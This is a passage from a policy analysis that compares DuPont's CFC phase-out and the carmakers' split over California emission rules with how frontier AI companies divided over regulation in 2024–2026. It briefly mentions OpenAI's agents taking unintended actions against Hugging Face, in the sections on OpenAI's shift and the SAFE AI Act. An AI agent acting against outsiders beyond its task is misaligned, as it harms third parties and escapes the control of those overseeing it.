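DuPont's customers began to abandon CFCs before federal agencies acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using them in its spray cans, and other consumer brands followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies then phased out most of the remaining aerosol uses. European governments rejected a phase-out, so producers such as Britain's ICI kept selling CFCs for spray cans. US manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market because of the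 American limits. They also had too much capacity, and prices barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade.

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits to other uses. DuPont helped producers and users of CFCs to form the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which opposed the plan. The alliance soon had little to do, because scientists lowered their forecasts of ozone loss and the Reagan administration had no enthusiasm for new rules. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. Its scientists had found several, but they were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs.

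### From a worldwide limit to a phase-out

British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. They couldn't say whether CFCs had caused it, but the discovery alarmed the public. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. One of them, Joe Steed, and the alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

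The alliance backed international limits in September 1986, and DuPont followed. In its position statement, DuPont wrote that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, but that scientists couldn't specify a safe rate of growth, so a worldwide limit would be prudent. It argued that only cooperation among countries would work. It estimated that substitutes could be available in volume in roughly five years if the market or regulators provided the incentive.

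A year later, representatives of 46 nations agreed on the Montreal Protocol. It froze CFC production at the 1986 level and then required cuts of 20 percent by 1994 and another 30 percent by 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. DuPont supported the treaty but still saw no scientific need for its cuts. A company spokeswoman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* said DuPont had spent $15 million looking for alternatives, which were five to seven years away and would cost two to five times as much as CFCs.

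In March 1988 an international scientific panel reported that ozone was already disappearing over the Northern Hemisphere. DuPont's Mac McFarland was the only industry scientist on the panel. Less than a week later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

| Date | Scientific evidence | DuPont's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Theory that CFCs destroy ozone | Opposes limits until research confirms the threat |
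| 1980 | Forecast of 16 percent ozone loss | Helps organise opposition to new limits |
| 1982–83 | Forecast falls to 2–4 percent | Has stopped funding research on substitutes |
| 1985–86 | Antarctic hole, cause unknown | Supports a worldwide limit |
| September 1987 | Cause of the hole still disputed | Supports the treaty, but sees no need for its cuts |
| March 1988 | Measured loss of 1.7–3 percent in the north | Announces a complete phase-out |

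### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont says it followed the science. It later told Congress that it had committed to the phase-out "voluntarily and unilaterally", more than two years before governments agreed on one. The speed of the 1988 decision supports DuPont's explanation. But an ozone hole of unknown cause persuaded the company to accept limits in 1986, although a forecast of 16 percent ozone loss had not done so in 1980.

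Maxwell and Briscoe emphasize profit more. CFCs had become a cheap commodity, while substitutes were hard to make and were projected to sell for five to ten times as much. Suppose a company sells 100 tonnes of a CFC at $1,000 a tonne and keeps 3 percent as profit, or $3,000. If a ban made its customers switch to a substitute at $6,000 a tonne, they might buy only 40 tonnes, but at a 15 percent margin the company would earn $36,000. Without the ban, customers would keep buying the CFC. The ban would also remove small producers that couldn't make the substitute.

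Most customers had little reason to fight the price rise. If a $500 refrigerator contains $5 of refrigerant, a fivefold increase in the refrigerant's price adds $20, or 4 percent, to the total cost. Customers cared more about having enough CFCs to service equipment they already owned, which is why DuPont's sudden announcement in 1988 worried some of its allies.

The profit explanation fits some of DuPont's choices better than others. In 1987 the company was still years from selling substitutes, although European producers suspected it had secretly made a breakthrough. DuPont also wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted 10. If its main aim had been to create a market for substitutes, it should have wanted a faster transition.

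In January 1990 DuPont testified that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. By 1991 DuPont's substitutes were much further along, and its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the timetable. President Bush then set a deadline of the end of 1995, six months earlier than the date DuPont had warned about.

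The threat of an American law better explains the change in 1986. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, EPA head Lee Thomas had earlier called for a 95 percent cut in production. A treaty that required a cut half as large and also bound ICI was a much better prospect, especially for DuPont, which had already lost sales to Europe under an American limit. The company's support depended on assurances from US officials that no provision would favour the Europeans.

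Fear of lawsuits is harder to document as a motive, and Maxwell and Briscoe explain DuPont's decision without it. DuPont would have looked bad in court if it had kept selling CFCs after one of its own scientists helped establish the damage they caused. But a patient with skin cancer would have struggled to prove that DuPont's CFCs were responsible.

DuPont could not control what regulators did next. Congress taxed windfall profits from CFCs and voted for an eventual ban on the most widely used substitute, which also damaged the ozone layer. Electronics companies, which had bought DuPont's most profitable CFC, switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for a replacement.

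### Four carmakers sign with California

American law lets California set its own limits on vehicle pollution if the EPA grants a waiver. Thirteen other states followed its rules in 2020, and together they accounted for over a third of new car sales, according to IVN's *Five Automakers Finalize Deal with California to Clean Up Car Emissions*. Carmakers first pushed the Trump administration to revisit the limits it inherited from President Obama. The administration went further than many of them wanted and proposed to freeze the national standards at the 2020 level and take away California's power to set stricter ones, which meant years of litigation. In June 2019, 17 carmakers asked Washington and California to agree on a single standard.

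The carmakers split on 25 July 2019, when Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW accepted a compromise with the California Air Resources Board (CARB). The four had 30 percent of US car sales (Cooke 2019, *California Strikes Deal with Four Automakers*). CARB's *California and major automakers reach groundbreaking framework agreement on clean emission standards* sets out the terms. The companies would cut greenhouse gas emissions from new cars by 3.7 percent a year for five years instead of 4.7 percent a year for four. Either schedule cuts emissions by about 17 percent in total. The companies also received extra credit for selling electric cars and agreed not to challenge California's authority.

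The compromise protected the carmakers that signed it if California won in court. If they had wanted only the smallest expected annual cut, signing would have made sense only if they thought California had at least about a 79 percent chance of keeping its stricter rules (3.7 divided by 4.7). They gave up more than this calculation includes, because they promised to meet the terms nationwide, not just in the states that followed California. They must therefore have valued something else, such as a good reputation or rules they could plan around. Some may already have been planning to build cleaner cars.

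General Motors (GM), Toyota, Fiat Chrysler and ten smaller carmakers sided with the federal government in the lawsuit over California's authority, according to an Associated Press report carried by CKOM. GM had long complained that separate state rules made planning difficult. It also earned good profit margins on pickup trucks, which pollute more, and lost money on electric cars.

Both sides said they wanted one national standard. *Four automakers, California strike compromise on vehicle emissions* (Shepardson, 2019) reported that the companies that signed with California described their deal as a way to keep nationwide requirements. For GM's side, a single standard meant that California would lose its power to set another. A company's call for uniform rules is therefore weak evidence of how strict it wants them to be, and the same is true of AI companies' calls for federal preemption.

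### The antitrust investigation

President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter on 21 August 2019. The Justice Department's antitrust division opened an investigation of the four companies the next day, according to *Testimony of John W. Elias* (Elias, 2020). Elias, a prosecutor in the division, told Congress that the division's political leaders had ordered the investigation and that the enforcement staff doubted its legal and factual basis.

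The U.S. Department of Justice (2020) denied any political interference, telling a senator in a letter that it had begun examining press reports in early August, before the president's tweets. The four companies had all signed a single statement that "we all agree" to the terms, which looked like an agreement among competitors. The department might have had a legitimate question and still have opened the formal case because the president was angry.

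In November the companies swore that each had made its own agreement with California. A colleague of Elias's with a key role in the case was optimistic that it would close by Thanksgiving. Instead, the division's leaders told staff to examine California's plan to buy state vehicles only from companies that met its standards, although the state bought fewer than 2,700 vehicles a year. The department closed the investigation in February 2020 without taking action. In August, California finalised a separate contract with each company, and Volvo joined them.

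AI developers could use the same structure, with each signing its own contract with a government on matching terms. The department's letter suggests that such separate contracts wouldn't amount to an agreement among competitors, but the department also warned in it that a state's involvement doesn't automatically protect companies that do agree with each other. Private plaintiffs could also argue that the companies had coordinated before they signed.

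### General Motors changes sides twice

In November 2020, after Joe Biden won the presidential election, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, withdrew the company from the lawsuit and urged other carmakers to do the same. She wrote that the goals of Biden, California and GM were aligned. The week before, GM had said that a new battery would make electric cars cost the same as petrol cars within five years (FOX 2 Detroit, *General Motors backs out of Trump lawsuit challenging California's clean-air standards*).

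If GM could soon sell electric cars at a profit, strict rules would hurt it less and might hurt slower rivals more. But the election also meant the side GM had backed was about to lose power. Because both happened in the same month, the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

GM's later conduct suggests that its support depended on both. Sales of electric cars levelled off in 2024, and Trump returned to office in 2025. Trellis' *Why General Motors lobbied against its own EV goals* (2026) reports that GM spent $20 million on lobbying that year and asked thousands of its employees to urge their senators to end California's waiver for a 2035 ban on new petrol cars. GM had already spent billions on electric car factories, which gave it a reason to want rules that favoured electric cars, but that reason wasn't strong enough when customers weren't buying them.

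By then the carmakers were largely united again. A trade group representing Ford, GM, Toyota, Volkswagen and others also asked Congress to overturn the waiver, according to Teslarati. Ford welcomed the vote, The Detroit News (2025) reported. A ban on new petrol cars is much stricter than the compromise Ford signed in 2019, so the company may not have changed its mind.

Congress revoked the waiver, and in February 2026 the EPA repealed all federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. Ford and Honda had asked the agency to keep some national rules. Ford said the existing rules were out of step with the market, but that having none would undermine the stability it needed to justify long-term investment. GM took no position.

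Repeal hasn't settled the rules. The Trump administration sued California in March over older limits still in force (Shepardson, 2026, *US sues California over zero emission vehicle, greenhouse gas rules*). In June the EPA sent four more of California's waivers to Congress for repeal. A federal judge temporarily blocked that attempt in September (Mindock, 2026, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA’s Zeldin may have misled Congress*). The courts had not decided the main cases by 3 November (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*).

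In June the carmakers' trade group complained about long-term uncertainty and warned a court that suddenly bringing back the Biden-era limits would have "disastrous consequences" (Guillén 2026, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*). The two complaints are consistent, because a company that has already changed its plans to suit a repeal would have to change them again if the limits returned.

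Truck makers had a similar experience. Several had joined a voluntary partnership with California, but in 2025 Daimler and other manufacturers sued the state. They complained of being "caught in a crossfire" between California and the federal government, according to JURIST's *US sues California over truck emission standards*. An agreement with one regulator makes the rules more predictable only as long as no other regulator challenges it.

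### What divided these companies, and where AI differs

Several conditions helped to break up the common positions. The table compares them with the conditions that frontier developers face.

| Condition | CFC producers | Carmakers | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing investment | Plants with thin profits | Profitable pickups, loss-making electric cars | Data centres that can also run existing models |
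| Safer or cleaner substitute | Known, but years from sale | On sale, usually at a loss | None for a frontier model |
| Planning time | Five to seven years for substitutes | Years for a new car | Years for a data centre, months for a model |
| Regulators | American, European and international | Federal government, California and its followers | States, federal government and foreign governments |
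| Main differences among companies | Ability to make substitutes | Mix of products, view of electric cars | Lead, income outside AI, beliefs about danger |

CFCs were a mature product that no longer earned much, so DuPont gave up little by agreeing to a limit. Frontier AI developers would give up far more. Anthropic's revenue, for example, is still growing fast, so a rule that slowed its next model might cost it a great deal. If growth slows and AI models become a cheap commodity, their developers should find a joint limit more acceptable.

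Carmakers valued stable rules because of their long planning cycles, and AI companies might value them because they build data centres. But a data centre is easier to repurpose than a petrol-engine factory, which can't easily switch to making batteries. If the law limits training, a data centre can still serve customers or run safety research. An AI company might therefore care more about whether it can use its chips at all than about the details of a limit on training.

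When an industry has several regulators, they can divide it by giving companies different ways to reduce their risk. Four carmakers accepted California's terms, while others hoped that the federal government would defeat California. AI developers could face a similar choice if a large state offered them a clear rule that the federal government was trying to override. How they split would depend on which government each developer expected to win.

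Other evidence fits the pattern badly. The car industry was a century old when it split in 2019 and had largely reunited by 2025, so age alone explains neither change. Toyota, which had sold hybrids for two decades, sided with the federal government, while Ford signed with California despite its dependence on pickups. CFC producers mostly moved in the same direction, but at different speeds. Commenting on DuPont's 1988 announcement, ICI's Mike Harris said it had long been clear that these CFCs would disappear.

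### Why famous splits can mislead

Historians write about DuPont and the California deal because such splits are unusual. They write less about industries that stayed united, even under the same conditions. Suppose 80 of 100 mature industries have large investments and several regulators, and one industry in ten splits whatever its conditions. Eight of the ten splits would then be in industries with those conditions, even though the conditions made no difference.

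To find out whether the conditions matter, a researcher would have to compare industries that split with similar ones that didn't. Kennard's study of climate lobbying made a similar comparison of individual companies and found that nearly all of those with a cost advantage stayed out of the lobbying. So DuPont may be a poor guide to what a typical company in its position would do.

### The missing substitute

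DuPont could direct its customers to substitutes for CFCs, but a frontier developer has no safe replacement for a more capable model. It could sell its existing models instead, which would satisfy customers who don't need the best one, but not those who want an agent to do a scientist's work. The closest equivalent to a CFC substitute would be a way to build equally capable models that are reliably safe.

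A developer that found a working safety method before its rivals would have a strong commercial reason to want a law requiring it. Amodei's proposal to block models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities could create a market for such a method, much as limits on CFCs created one for substitutes. If no developer had a method that worked, the law would delay everyone who reached the threshold. It might still encourage companies to look for one, since DuPont neglected substitutes when it expected no limits on CFCs and resumed work on them once it expected limits.

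The developer would also have to prove that its method worked. Chemists could test how much ozone a substitute destroyed, and regulators could count the tonnes of CFCs that each company made. DuPont had helped build the system for reporting production. There is no comparable way to measure how safe a frontier model is or how fast a developer is progressing. Even with good measurements, DuPont's early substitutes only partly solved the problem, because some still destroyed ozone and others contributed to global warming.

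Foreign producers were also easier to include. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated the CFC business, and most were in countries that were willing to negotiate. Developing countries, where demand for CFCs was growing, could have undermined the treaty. In 1990 richer countries persuaded them to take part by offering a fund to help pay for the change and promising access to the new technology, but refused to make companies license it. Chinese AI developers are already close to the frontier, so money and access to safety techniques would probably do less to persuade China to accept a limit.

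## How the AI industry has divided over regulation, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI, much faster than DuPont, which took 14 years to go from opposing limits on CFCs to giving up the chemicals, went from opposing a California safety bill to asking Congress for mandatory national rules in about two years. During those two years, AI companies and their investors took sides on several laws and spent tens of millions of dollars on elections. This record is better evidence of what they want than their statements about pacing. A law has definitions, penalties and a starting date, so a company that dislikes it has to object to something in particular.

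### Laws that made companies choose

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models based on their size rather than how people used them.

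The laws that followed were milder. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it has no audit or shutdown requirement and adds no new liability for disasters. New York's RAISE Act ended up close to SB 53 after the governor negotiated changes. The EU's AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but signing gives them an easier way to show that they comply.

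In 2025 Congress considered barring states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws, without putting any federal safety standard in their place.

| Measure | Supported or signed | Opposed or resisted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after changes | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | The governor vetoed it |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
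| EU code of practice (2025) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral; xAI for the safety chapter only | Meta | In use |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI asked for another way to comply | Became law |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | OpenAI and Anthropic, once the governor had signed it | Andreessen Horowitz; Anthropic's Jack Clark called an earlier version too broad | Became law |

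AI companies grew more supportive of state laws partly because the laws contained less for them to oppose. OpenAI now says it supports SB 53, but that doesn't mean it would accept SB 1047 today.

Companies that signed the EU code didn't necessarily want the AI Act. In July 2025, the month Mistral said it would sign, its chief executive joined the heads of Airbus, BNP Paribas, Carrefour and other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act. Once the law existed, Mistral preferred a clear way to comply with it. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

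It is harder to tell what the silent companies wanted, since a company can stay quiet while its trade association objects on its behalf. Lobbying filings help only a little, because US companies have to list the bills they lobbied on but not which side they took. The filings do show how much companies spent. In 2025 Meta reported more than $26 million of federal lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each.

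### The fight over federal preemption

Federal preemption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. The national law can set a ceiling, which bars states from passing stricter rules, or a floor, which allows them to.

Whether federal law sets a ceiling or a floor for state rules matters a lot to a frontier developer because it trains one model for the whole country. Suppose federal law required one audit a year and California required two. The developer would do one audit if the federal law were a ceiling and two if it were a floor. Because it can't audit the model only for Californians, a floor would in effect let the strictest large state set the rule for everyone. A ceiling therefore benefits a developer most when the federal requirement is weak.

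After the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws, the Trump administration kept trying to limit them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists an executive order on a national AI framework in December 2025 and recommendations to Congress in March 2026, and notes that states kept passing AI laws. In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill to override state laws. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Lori Trahan finally agreed because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

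The draft Great American AI Act came out in June 2026 and would have overridden state laws for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the trade group NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, broadly supported the draft and liked the uniformity it offered, but worried about its compulsory audits.

More than 130 organisations wanted Congress to reject the draft. In their letter, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, they accepted that some provisions were worthwhile but called the ban on state regulation "the heart of this proposal". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some companies and labour groups also objected.

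Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override of state law when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to PolicyRisk's summary, that version would have barred states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. States could still have protected minors, set conditions for their own purchases and regulated businesses that use AI. A bank or hospital that bought an AI model would therefore still have faced different rules in different states.

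In September, Senate negotiators proposed a different deal. Their draft would have overridden state laws but imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two days later, in a letter to senators published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), safety and consumer groups asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and minimum requirements that states could exceed.

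By December the bills contained most of what the groups wanted, but they had not yet become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

### How OpenAI changed its position

In March 2025 OpenAI proposed relief from state laws for companies that voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. That August, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code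 and had committed to testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. The proposal would therefore have let OpenAI comply with the California law without doing anything new.

OpenAI then moved in steps:

- **June 2026:** It published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026), which proposed a national framework built on the state laws and a stronger CAISI. It wanted compulsory federal evaluations before release, but CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) reported that it didn't want regulators to decide whether a model could be deployed.
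- **July:** Lehane praised states for passing similar laws, which he called "reverse federalism" because the states could create a national standard for Congress to adopt. But in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) he also warned of a patchwork, and said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.
- **September:** OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules before it adjourned and endorsed four more California bills. One of them, SB 813, sets up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks.

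In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), Lehane wrote that the recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to reconsider some California bills it had not previously endorsed. Forkast instead linked the change to the attack on Hugging Face. Both explanations fit the September change, but the June proposal came before the attack and the model that led it, so neither can explain that proposal. It appeared a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, when some kind of federal testing already looked likely.

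OpenAI and Anthropic also had a commercial reason. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, as The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted, and investors like to know which rules a company will face. Altman postponed OpenAI's listing two days after Lehane's post, so the listing can't have been the whole explanation.

The endorsements are also weaker evidence because OpenAI made them after all four California bills had passed the legislature. By then it could no longer weaken the bills, which needed only Newsom's signature. The endorsements still had some value, since Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 after OpenAI and others opposed it. But a company risks more when it supports a bill that legislators are still writing.

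The change from July to September was limited. In July Lehane worried about states adding requirements beyond a common core. In September he wrote that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place". He still preferred assessments at the federal level and wanted startups and small developers left out. He didn't say whether a regulator should be able to overrule a company that disagreed about when to slow down.

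### Who paid for the campaigns

AI companies and their executives also fought over regulation in elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and campaigned for one national framework in place of state laws. Public First started a few months later to counter it.

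| Group | Main donors | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and OpenAI investors including Andreessen Horowitz | Light national rules that override state laws |
| Meta's groups | Meta | State legislators who favour AI development |
| Public First and its allies | Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and others; Anthropic funds an associated non-profit | Tighter regulation |

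Meta concentrated on the states, where most of the new laws were coming from. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. The company said it was responding to a growing number of inconsistent regulations.

Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42 percent, supporting or opposing one New York candidate, Alex Bores. He became Leading the Future's first target because he had written the RAISE Act. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June, but said the spending had helped raise the issue of AI. Some of the advertisements against him attacked his former job at the data company Palantir instead of his AI law, so his defeat is weak evidence of what voters thought of the law.

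After the primaries, the super PACs became cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge's sources thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI and its data centres had become. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, reports that the network had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October and still reported $34 million in hand. The network had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

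Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the candidate the AI super PACs backed most heavily in November's general election lost in South Carolina, and that most of the Republicans they backed also lost. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Republicans lost control of Congress in the same election, so many of these candidates might have lost whatever their views on AI.

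Win rates aren't a good guide either. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts combined spending by crypto and AI super PACs at $250 million, including $170 million from crypto. The main crypto network, on which Leading the Future modelled itself, claimed to have backed the winner in about 92 percent of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A network that spends mostly in safe seats can report a similar record without changing any result. It may still gain the goodwill of members of Congress who were going to win anyway.

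### Three bills in December 2026

Three bills to regulate frontier AI were before Congress or in draft in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table is based on Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
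| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government-set safety standards before internal or external use |
| Limit on pace | None | None | CAISI may require one |

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require enough human oversight to effectively ban fully automated AI research. No other proposal in Congress had directly addressed the pace of AI development. The act would also make developers liable when their models took unintended actions against outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face.

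The bill gives CAISI a power but lets it decide whether and how to use it. A company that values clear triggers would prefer a threshold written into the law. In the announcement *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy nonetheless presents the bill as giving companies "clear rules".

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the limits on the pace of development could begin in July 2028. In Gan's baseline, a full-speed takeoff that began the day the bill passed would be over by then.

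These bills have little corporate backing. *What They're Saying* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan) collects praise for the July version of the FRONTIER Act from research institutes, safety groups and organisations involved in auditing AI, but none from an AI developer. The announcement of the SAFE AI Act quotes only its sponsors. OpenAI had called the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan a productive step with many provisions worth supporting, and said in September that it expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". Neither statement commits OpenAI to any of the three December bills, all of which would give the government the power over deployment that the company argued against in June.

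The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for on 30 November, but it lets CAISI set limits on pace instead of writing a waiting period and thresholds into the law. Anthropic could reasonably ask for protection against arbitrary use of that power, given its dispute with the Pentagon. If Anthropic opposed the clause granting it altogether, the company's support for pacing would be hard to believe.

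Startups have less reason to fear these bills than some of their investors suggest. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the limit in the draft that Sacks attributed to Anthropic. The startup in the earlier example, whose training runs double in size every six months, would still cross any fixed limit eventually, but it would take about 40 months to cross this one, compared with 20 for the draft's.

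### Alliances that change with the issue

In July 2026, nearly every major technology company signed an open letter asking the Trump administration to protect open-weight models. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort and OpenAI joined after a short delay, but Anthropic didn't sign, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). At the time, officials were arguing over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models.

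Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using them would do nothing to prevent misuse by criminals and hostile states. He wanted compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. This concedes less to open-weight developers than it seems to, because they can't recall a model after releasing it.

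OpenAI therefore sided with Nvidia and Microsoft on open models. Within days it also sided with Anthropic on pacing, as both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their employees' July statement. The two positions are compatible. Lehane argued in September that most open models compete on cost, control and response speed rather than at the frontier, so a frontier rule could leave them unaffected. He may be right for now, but the best open models are only months behind the frontier.

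The table shows where each group stands on three things that the word "regulation" tends to blur together.

| Group | A binding safety rule | One national rule | A limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | As a minimum that states can exceed | Yes, with specific proposals |
| OpenAI | Yes, since June 2026 | Yes, but backs state laws until Congress acts | In principle, without figures |
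| Google and Microsoft | Both signed the EU code | Lobbied in 2025 to suspend state laws | Their leaders support the idea |
| Meta | Refused the EU code | Yes, and spends on state races | No |
| Nvidia | Sees no need for new regulation | Yes | No |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Only light rules | Yes | No |
| Startups | Mostly want exemptions | Useful if they grow | Little direct effect |
| Open-weight developers | Fear duties that continue after release | Depends on what it covers | Would help them catch up if it bound only the frontier |
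| Businesses that buy AI | Some in Europe asked for a delay | Helps only if it covers use as well as development | Little, if existing models are good enough |

The last three rows are based partly on inferences from commercial interests. Startups and business customers rarely take a common position, and the investors and developers who claim to speak for them have their own interests.

### Rules, uniformity and speed

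Meta's complaint about a patchwork of state laws is probably sincere, but it also wants each law to be light. It rejected the EU code over its contents, even though the code offered one text for 27 countries. A company that mainly wanted uniformity should have welcomed a single rule, even a strict one. The companies that lobbied for the ten-year ban also wanted lighter regulation as well as uniformity, since the ban would have removed state rules without creating a national one.

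Anthropic's opposition to that ban is some of the best evidence that it wants a rule for its own sake. The ban would have freed Anthropic from state requirements and required nothing in return. Amodei's main objection was that Congress had no federal standard to replace them. A company trying to burden its rivals might also have opposed the ban, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly required things that Anthropic and its largest rivals already did, so keeping those laws would have added little to the rivals' burden.

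OpenAI's record up to July 2026 suggests that it wanted uniform rules more than strict ones. It repeatedly asked for state requirements that matched federal or European ones and objected to inconsistency. Its endorsement of SB 813 in September went against that preference, because it accepted state-approved assessors although it would have preferred federal ones. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Schiff of California welcomed the companies' calls for regulation but wanted the law to require independent monitors for all of them.

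Companies have rarely had to take a position on a limit on speed. Neither the state laws nor the EU code contains one, so a company could support every measure in the first table and still want to race. The clause in the SAFE AI Act gives companies their first chance to support or oppose such a limit in an American bill.

### When money and statements point in different directions

The clearest conflict is at OpenAI. The company says it supported the RAISE Act, while its president, Greg Brockman, helped finance a network that spent heavily to defeat Alex Bores, the legislator who wrote it. Brockman donated his own money, which OpenAI doesn't control. The network says it wants national rules instead of state ones, which is compatible with wanting regulation. But Bores was running for Congress, where he could have worked on a national law. Opposing him there didn't reduce the number of state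 laws, and it warned other legislators that they might face similar opposition if they wrote one.

The spending against Bores ended in June, before the attack on Hugging Face and before OpenAI's appeal to Congress. Brockman may have since changed his mind along with the company, as his November essay with Altman suggests.

Google has a milder version of the same problem. Hassabis called the direction of Amodei's plan correct, but a year earlier the *Financial Times* had reported that lobbyists for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year ban. Google justified this by saying that a national framework should replace a chaotic patchwork of state rules, but the ban contained no such framework. Hassabis could still believe in pacing, since he runs only one part of Google and its lobbyists answer to others.

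Anthropic's donations match its statements more closely. Its gifts to the non-profit associated with Public First, including one of $20 million, came with a condition that the money not be used on elections. The condition formally keeps Anthropic out of individual races, but the gifts could still help fund campaigns indirectly. If the non-profit had planned to spend $5 million of other people's donations on policy work, it could use Anthropic's gift for that work and spend the $5 million on campaigns. The gifts confirm what Anthropic wants, but they don't show why, because the rules they support might also benefit the company commercially.

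Meta has resisted restrictions more consistently than any other large developer. It rejected the EU code, spent money to influence state legislatures and declined to join a coordinated slowdown. Its signature on the White House accord fits that record, because the accord has no penalties.

How Leading the Future spends its remaining millions will be another test of whether OpenAI's leaders act on the company's stated position. Helping candidates who back a strong national law would be consistent with what Lehane asked for in September. But if the network spent the money against the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, OpenAI's president would be helping to pay for a campaign against the kind of law his company says the country needs.
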